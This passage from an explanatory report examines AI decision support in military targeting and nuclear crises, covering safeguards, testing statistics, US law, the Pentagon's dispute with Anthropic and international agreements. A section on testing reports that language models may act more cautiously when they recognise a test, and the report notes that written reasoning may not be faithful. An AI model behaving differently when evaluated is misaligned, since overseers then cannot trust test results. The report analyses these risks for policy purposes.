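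Observers disagree about how quickly armed forces are integrating AI into nuclear command. Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to do so. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), say nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, planning and office work, though they mention the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems as one area where work continues. Their account is more specific than Kimball's, but it covers only the United States, and much of the relevant information is secret in every country.

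Conventional decision support may matter more for now than nuclear decision support. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department by McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), assumes that nuclear use would most likely grow out of a major conventional war. If so, a system like Maven could affect nuclear risk even with no connection to nuclear weapons.

AI decision support could lead to war by helping a state find another state's missiles before they are fired. Armed forces call efforts to stop a missile before takeoff "left of launch" operations, and The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that AI could make them more tempting. The article's tone is openly alarmed, but it identifies a real difficulty. Officers can check a reported launch against radar, but they can't check a forecast of a launch that way because no missile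 is in the air yet. If they act on the forecast and destroy the launcher, they may never find out whether the forecast was right.

### The case that AI makes war less likely

AI could make warnings more reliable by comparing the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or by flagging sensor readings that no longer make sense. Agahi considers the second use especially valuable because technical faults caused several past nuclear alarms. In 1979, for example, a program that checked the main display against the raw sensor data might have shown that the attack was simulated before any aircraft took off.

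Earlier detection could also give leaders more time. If a missile will land in 30 minutes, staff need ten minutes to confirm the launch and forces need another ten to carry out an order, the leader has ten minutes to decide. Software that confirms the launch in five minutes would give the leader 15. McDonnell and colleagues list longer decision time among the ways AI could reduce nuclear risk, and shorter decision time among the ways it could increase it. They classify analysis, planning and decision support as uses that could do either.

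Clearer information can prevent wars that begin with a misjudgment. If analysts can quickly establish that a rival's troops have brought no ammunition or field hospitals to a military exercise, they can tell their government that the troops are probably not preparing to attack. A government that knows its opponent's strength is also less likely to start a war in the false belief that it will win easily. But accurate information can also encourage an attack by revealing that an opponent is weak.

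Horowitz argues that armed forces are more cautious than many warnings about AI and nuclear war assume, because they want weapons that work, test them extensively and dislike giving up control. American commanders, for instance, chose to keep crews aboard the B-21 nuclear bomber. Leaders also try to keep their options open in a crisis, which gives them a strong reason not to let software commit them to a strike. Horowitz accepts that Russia's interest in Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, is a large exception.

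A government might also give up some control over its nuclear threats on purpose. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe a survey of British members of parliament and the public about a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia. They conclude that automation could make a nuclear threat more believable because a person who might back down has less control over it. The argument from military caution doesn't fully account for this incentive.

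Too little trust in AI can also be dangerous. Horowitz expects people to trust new technologies too much at first and then too little. He compares the second period to the American Civil War, when Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better repeating ones. If officers ignored a reliable system that identified an alarm as false, their distrust of AI would increase the risk of war.

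Some supporters of AI in nuclear operations want to keep it out of the most dangerous decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) sees benefits in tasks such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, but also finds significant risks and insists on meaningful human control. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions but wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how crises escalate. Some models in the crisis games described earlier escalated readily when the rules rewarded it, which is a reason to be careful with Peters's recommendation.

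### An experiment on knowing the rival's AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports one of the few experiments on how AI affects human decisions in a nuclear crisis. In 2023, researchers at the think tank asked 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security to play a country whose ally faced a nuclear-armed rival. They told one group how much AI the rival used and left the other uncertain. The researchers had planned the rival's moves beforehand, so it escalated in both groups.

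In the opening round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, economic, informational and military options. The groups didn't differ significantly in the average severity of their choices, or in how they rated nuclear risk after the rival's later attacks. CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

There were signs of a difference within those averages. Players who knew about the rival's AI chose the mildest kind of response ten times, while the uncertain group chose it four times. In the last round, after widespread conventional attacks, the uncertain group chose a significantly stronger conventional response. Some of its members argued that they had to "escalate to de-escalate" because they didn't know how the rival made decisions.

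The experiment is useful evidence about uncertainty, but it doesn't test whether AI failures cause escalation. Both groups knew that the rival had AI, and neither had to deal with a wrong recommendation from its own software. The study had only 29 players, so it could also have missed all but very large differences. CSIS acknowledges the small sample and calls for further games with different levels of AI.

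The players worried that the rival's automated systems might mistake extra surveillance flights for preparation to attack. CSIS replies that wars are rare, so a system trained on past events should normally predict that no war is coming. This is a fair point about ordinary crises, but a system that nearly always predicts peace is little use for warning. Developers who want to detect rare attacks may adjust it to give more alarms.

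### Can AI find hidden nuclear forces?

AI could weaken crisis stability even if it never made a mistake. Countries such as Russia and China put some nuclear missiles on trucks so that an enemy can't find them all. Drones and satellites could watch the roads, and software could combine their pictures fast enough to follow the trucks. At sea, networks of sensors might detect submarines as they pass through narrow waters. If a government thought its rival could find its trucks and submarines, it would have more reason to fire its missiles early.

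Destroying every launcher would still be difficult. Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each of a country's 50 mobile launchers, independently of the others. The attacker would have only about a 0.5 percent chance of destroying them all. Even with a 99 percent chance for each launcher, at least one would survive about 40 percent of the time.

Horowitz adds that after locating a launcher, the attacker must pass on its position and hit it before it moves. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour will be 20 kilometres away after half an hour. Submarines are even harder to target, because small underwater drones have limited power and struggle to communicate through water, and watching even a narrow passage would take a very large number of sensors.

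In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist emphasises that AI can help states deceive enemy sensors as well as detect enemy forces. If decoys and false signals improve as quickly as surveillance, an attacker will remain unsure whether it has found all of its enemy's missiles.

Crisis stability depends on what governments believe. A country that wrongly thinks its launchers are exposed may act as if they were. Its rival could make this worse by boasting about its surveillance, and would find it hard to correct the belief without revealing how its sensors work.

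### Where the two sides disagree

Nobody has publicly traced a war between states to a failure in an AI decision support system. This is weak evidence about the future, because armed forces have used machine learning on a large scale for only about a decade. If the yearly chance of such a war were 1 percent, ten years would pass without one about 90 percent of the time, and even at 5 percent, this would happen about 60 percent of the time. Horowitz, who is more optimistic than many, accepts that there isn't yet enough evidence to settle the question.

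Much of the disagreement over whether AI will stabilise crises is therefore about how people will use the time it saves. Optimists assume that leaders will use it to check and think, while pessimists assume that armed forces will act sooner, either by choice or because a rival's speed forces them to. Conventional targeting gives some support to the pessimists, since American forces used faster software to strike more targets in Iran. Nuclear commanders have different incentives, because they gain nothing by launching more often.

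Military caution may also vary between countries. Horowitz argues that governments confident in their second-strike forces have little reason to take risks with AI, whereas more vulnerable ones, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may find automation attractive. Autocratic rulers may also prefer software to officers who could disobey them. If he is right, the governments most likely to automate are often those that already have the lowest threshold for striking, and American restraint would be weak evidence about the risk elsewhere.

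The risk also depends on whether conventional and nuclear systems remain separate. The optimists' argument about careful testing is strongest for equipment that armed forces build solely for nuclear use, and weaker for a conventional intelligence platform that receives new software every month and also sends reports to a nuclear headquarters. Officers there might reject an untested AI warning system but rely on a report from that platform without knowing that a language model wrote it.

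## Which safeguards exist, and how much of the risk do they cover?

A safeguard usually addresses only one kind of failure. For example, checking a recent photograph can reveal that a target record is outdated, but not that a planning tool gives too little weight to civilian deaths. The table matches common safeguards with the failures they address.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
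|---|---|---|
| Narrow use | Unfamiliar tasks and vague success criteria | Staff under pressure use the system for other things |
| Confidence reporting | Users who can't tell strong outputs from weak ones | The scores are wrong in new conditions |
| Logging | Errors that nobody can trace | The log helps only after the strike |
| Realistic testing | Distribution shift and known kinds of deception | Rare errors and new enemy tricks |
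| Fallback without AI | Sabotage, lost data links or a withdrawn model | Too few people know how to do the work |
| Deployment criteria | Use in places where the system performs badly | Commanders waive the criteria |
| Independent target vetting | False records and automation bias | The reviewers use the same false record |
| Training | Too much or too little trust | Users still lack the information they need |
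| Named responsibility | Checks that everyone leaves to someone else | The named person lacks time or authority |

### Limits, logs and fallbacks

CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use a system. If a launcher detector works well in open desert but badly in towns, a commander could allow it in the desert by day and require an analyst to identify anything it marks within a kilometre of a town. Language models are harder to limit this way because staff can use the same text box to ask about fuel stocks and about an enemy's intentions.

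Logs record which data and model version produced a recommendation, who approved it and when. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to keep such records, along with the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. The written reasoning is weaker evidence than the rest of the log, because a model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with how it reached its answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask for "faithful" reasoning, but developers have no dependable way to confirm that an explanation is faithful.

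A fallback plan needs people as well as procedures. With software, 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps reportedly match the output of 2,000. Without it, those 20 could do only about 1 percent of that work, even if they had kept all their skills, so the corps would have to decide beforehand which targets to drop.

### Checks by people

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want a person to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. At 340 targets a day and four stages, this would require 1,360 reviews a day. Repeated reviews of the same file would add little, as with the five checks described earlier, so a force short of analysts would probably do better to review each target once with a new photograph.

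One proposal is to make a named person responsible for each engagement in which AI generated the target. That person would have a strong reason to ask how old the evidence is. But in the Minab case, they would probably have been a commander with no access to the note that identified the school. Unless somebody is also responsible for the accuracy of the database, its errors will remain, no matter who takes the blame for the strike.

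CSET suggests that units appoint "responsible AI officers" to record system flaws and user mistakes and report them to a higher authority, much as the armed services already report safety mishaps. If one headquarters discovers that a detector confuses water tankers with launchers, reporting the flaw could alert every other headquarters that uses the detector. The experiments with cadets give some reason to support training, which would help staff recognise such mistakes.

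### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers give a system 300 realistic cases and it gets every one right. If its true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1 percent, which would still mean ten failures in every 1,000 recommendations.

Statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate an upper limit on a failure rate by dividing three by the number of trials without a failure. The next table applies it to a campaign the size of the one in Iran, where the Pentagon counted about 13,000 targets.

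| Trials without a failure | Highest error rate not ruled out at 95% confidence | Errors in 13,000 recommendations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 130 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 13 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be much lower. One failure in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble the cases the system will meet in use. If the 300 pictures show only 30 different launchers, each photographed ten times, they may provide little more evidence than 30 trials, and the limit would then be about 10 percent. If the testers took all the pictures in the desert, the result is little evidence of how well the system works in forests.

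Each version of a model needs its own tests because an update can introduce new errors. The Pentagon aims to field new commercial models within 30 days. To rule out an error rate above 0.1 percent in that time, testers would have to run about 100 cases a day and know the right answer to each. They might manage this for pictures of trucks, but for courses of action there is often no right answer to check against.

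A force can also keep testing after it starts using a system. Each month, an independent team could investigate a random sample of 300 recommendations using new evidence. This would give the same statistical limit, but for the current war and enemy. Incident reports can't replace the sample, because they include only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

### Models that recognise tests

Language models may behave differently when they detect signs of a test, as they did in Chupilkin's experiment on their willingness to start a war. A test that finds no problems is therefore weaker evidence of reliability for a language model than for an image detector.

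Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of the 300 cases as tests and answers those more cautiously than it would in a real headquarters. Only the other 60 cases show how it behaves in normal use, and 60 trials without a failure rule out only error rates above about 5 percent. The testers would still report 300 correct answers, and they wouldn't know which 60 cases the model had failed to recognise as tests.

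Testers can make this less likely by using unedited files from past operations instead of invented scenarios. They could also run a new model alongside a staff's ordinary work without showing the staff its answers, then compare those answers with the staff's decisions and with what later turned out to be true. This would take time, but testers could learn how often the model gives bad recommendations without anyone acting on them.

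### American rules

The Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack targets that a person has selected, but not software that recommends targets. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, officials have given this software little scrutiny because they presume that software preserves human judgment if it shapes the decision to use force but doesn't carry it out. The directive may therefore require senior officials to approve a missile that chooses one target by itself before the Pentagon develops it, but it requires no such approval for software that recommends a thousand targets a day.

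Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited new threats and lessons from the Iran war, and mentioned autonomous mine-hunting and missile defence. An update for those purposes could give autonomous weapons more freedom and still not cover decision support.

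Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy, comes closer to filling the gap. It orders the Pentagon to form a team to assess AI models across the department and, by June 2027, to write a standard framework for those assessments. Because the section concerns models rather than weapons, it should cover a language model inside a targeting platform. But testing the model alone would not have found the wrong entry for the school in Minab, because the error was in a database. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing in the meantime because the systems are already in use.

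Congress has not yet passed the 2027 act. The House version would create a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework to put new models into service faster (MeriTalk, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). The Senate version includes a provision by Senator Mark Kelly to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). This provision alone would change little in targeting, because commanders already approve each strike. It would matter more if it led to rules on what commanders must see before approving a strike.

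The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own version, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Congressional staff were still negotiating a compromise in late November. If Congress doesn't pass one by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and a new Congress under Democratic control starts again.

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy works against these safeguards by treating slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Cuts to independent review offices also work against them. In May 2025 Hegseth reduced the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees realistic testing of major weapons, from 94 people to 46, arguing that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. His cuts to the civilian-protection teams before the Minab strike removed another group of independent reviewers.

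### Legal review

Legal review of new weapons is another safeguard. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires member states to determine whether a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", would break international law. The United States never joined the treaty, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends a target counts as a means or method of warfare. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to treat such software as one and make the reviews mandatory.

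Such a review could examine whether a system can tell a clinic from a munitions store and in what conditions it fails. But if the supplier replaces the model a month later, the lawyers will have reviewed software that is no longer in use. A state would need to decide which updates are large enough to require a new review.

The law also requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and this duty already applies when they use decision-support software. But what is feasible depends partly on the time available, and a force that decides to strike 1,000 targets in a day leaves itself less time to verify each one.

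### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also limit how armed forces use its model. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes". In its January strategy, the Pentagon had already told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. After the talks failed, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026 under two laws, which let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's products from defence contracts.

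The Pentagon argues that a company should not be able to veto a lawful operation. It told the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms (Steptoe, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*). Officials feared that soldiers could die if the model refused to cooperate during a battle. This worry is reasonable for any system a headquarters depends on. However, Anthropic later resolved the refusals (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

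Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that existing law has not kept up with the surveillance AI makes possible. In court, the company says the government punished it for speaking publicly about AI safety. It also says the ruling against it would let the Pentagon use a law meant for hostile foreign actors against any contractor that refuses its demands.

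On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one of the designations because the law behind it concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The judge also found that the government had retaliated against protected speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a law about risks from "any person", which the majority read as requiring no hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

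Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). No decision had been reported by then, and the designation remained in force.

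The two sides describe Anthropic's limits differently. In a November interview relayed by Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said that the company's terms prohibited "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. But CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reported in March that the terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, as long as people made all targeting decisions. By that account, Anthropic permitted most of the decision support described in earlier sections. Its limits would not have prevented the Minab strike, which people reviewed and approved.

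A supplier's terms also cover only its own model. Michael told reporters in September that all of the Maven work had moved away from Claude "months ago" and that its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI says its agreement includes limits on autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and high-stakes automated decisions, but the Pentagon could replace OpenAI too. A law like the one Kelly proposed would apply to any model the Pentagon bought, and voters could hold the lawmakers who wrote it to account. Until Congress passes such a law, contracts may be among the few outside limits on how the Pentagon uses these models.

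### International commitments

No global agreement regulates military AI, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, although several overlapping non-binding frameworks exist. NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it excludes systems intended only for military use.

None of the measures in the next table legally binds any state, and none provides for inspections.

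| Measure | Who joined | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, 2023 | The United States and nearly 60 other states by late 2024, but not China or Russia | Yes |
| REAIM summit, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Yes, in general terms |
| REAIM summit, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States but not China | Yes, in general terms |
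| REAIM summit, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of the 85 states present, without the United States or China | Yes, in general terms |
| UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, 2024 | 159 states voted for it; Russia and North Korea voted against | Yes, in general terms |
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | No, only the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US–China AI dialogue, 2026 | The United States and China | Not specified in the public announcements |

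The American-led declaration is the most detailed. Its members say they will carry out legal reviews, train their staff, define what each system is for, test it throughout its life and keep the ability to switch it off. These promises match many of the safeguards described above. But each government decides for itself how much testing is enough, and none has to publish the results.

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits. The summit declarations have become more specific since 2023, but the most important military powers have dropped out. China joined the first declaration but not the second, and neither China nor the United States joined the third, in A Coruña. The 35 states that signed the third can still set standards for their own forces, but it doesn't commit the United States, which runs Maven.

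The General Assembly also adopted a resolution in late 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It addresses the dangers discussed in the previous section more directly than the general resolution does, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi does not address AI's influence on the information leaders receive. They affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a government could fully honour this promise while software chose every report its leader saw. The statement still has some value because it was the first time the two countries had agreed on this point, and openly abandoning it would damage either government politically.

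In September 2026 the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. The two governments use different names for the talks, which suggests they may not yet agree on the subject. If the channel covers military systems, it could be more useful in a crisis than any of the broader declarations.

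### Why compliance is hard to check

Arms control usually depends on things that inspectors can measure. A 1987 treaty required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20 missile but let it keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons that their warheads gave off. Software has no equivalent measurement. An inspector who examined a planning model could not tell whether its owner had replaced it the next day, and even a full copy of its parameters would not show how staff used its advice.

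States can still take confidence-building measures, steps such as notification or information-sharing that reduce the chance of unintended war. During the Cold War, rivals set up direct telephone lines, invited observers to exercises and agreed on rules for encounters between warships at sea. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) suggests crisis hotlines, shared incident reports, joint exercises and published descriptions of what a model can do. It also points out that UN negotiations on conventional weapons focus on what states recognise as weapons, which leaves out much of the AI that could affect a conflict. Directive 3000.09 excludes decision support for a similar reason.

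A hotline can be useful even when neither side can fully verify what the other tells it. If one state's malicious code spread into a rival's nuclear warning centre, as in the earlier example, that state could call to admit this and explain how to stop the code. The call would give the rival a reason to wait, and its engineers could check part of the story. But a state planning an attack could make the same call to gain time, so both sides would need to agree in peacetime on what evidence to exchange.

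Governments also dislike revealing what their systems can do. Shoker and colleagues see a partial way around this, because safety research is often separate from performance research. Two rivals could share a test for false missile warnings without sharing the software that passes it. Each would still have to trust the other to run the test honestly, but both might find faults they had an equal interest in fixing.

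### Does restraint cost speed?

The main objection to these safeguards is that a rival may not adopt them. An army that spends a year testing a system could lose a war before the tests are finished if its opponent puts a similar one into service immediately. Robert Work, who started Project Maven, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". A government that takes this possibility seriously has an understandable reason to accept some errors.

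CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) argues that armed forces also lose by adopting a technology too early. During the Second World War, Germany diverted money from proven weapons into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured before the war ended. Unreliable software can waste missiles and aircraft as well as money, and soldiers who have seen it fail may stop using it. CNAS also accepts that the pressure to shorten tests is strongest just before and during a war, when mistakes do the most harm.

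Which argument is stronger depends partly on what an army is short of. Suppose a fast system recommends 1,000 targets a day and identifies 80 percent of them correctly, while a slower, better-tested one recommends 700 and identifies 95 percent correctly. If the army has enough missiles to strike every recommended target, the fast system leads to more correct strikes, 800 against 665, but also more wrong ones, 200 against 35. If the army has only enough missiles for 400 targets a day, the fast system leads to 320 correct strikes and 80 wrong ones, and the slower system to 380 correct strikes and 20 wrong ones.

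The safeguards also differ in how much time they take. Logging adds almost no delay, and testers can run a new model in the background while the old one stays in service. Independent vetting slows a strike, so a commander might require it for buildings but not for launchers that are about to move.
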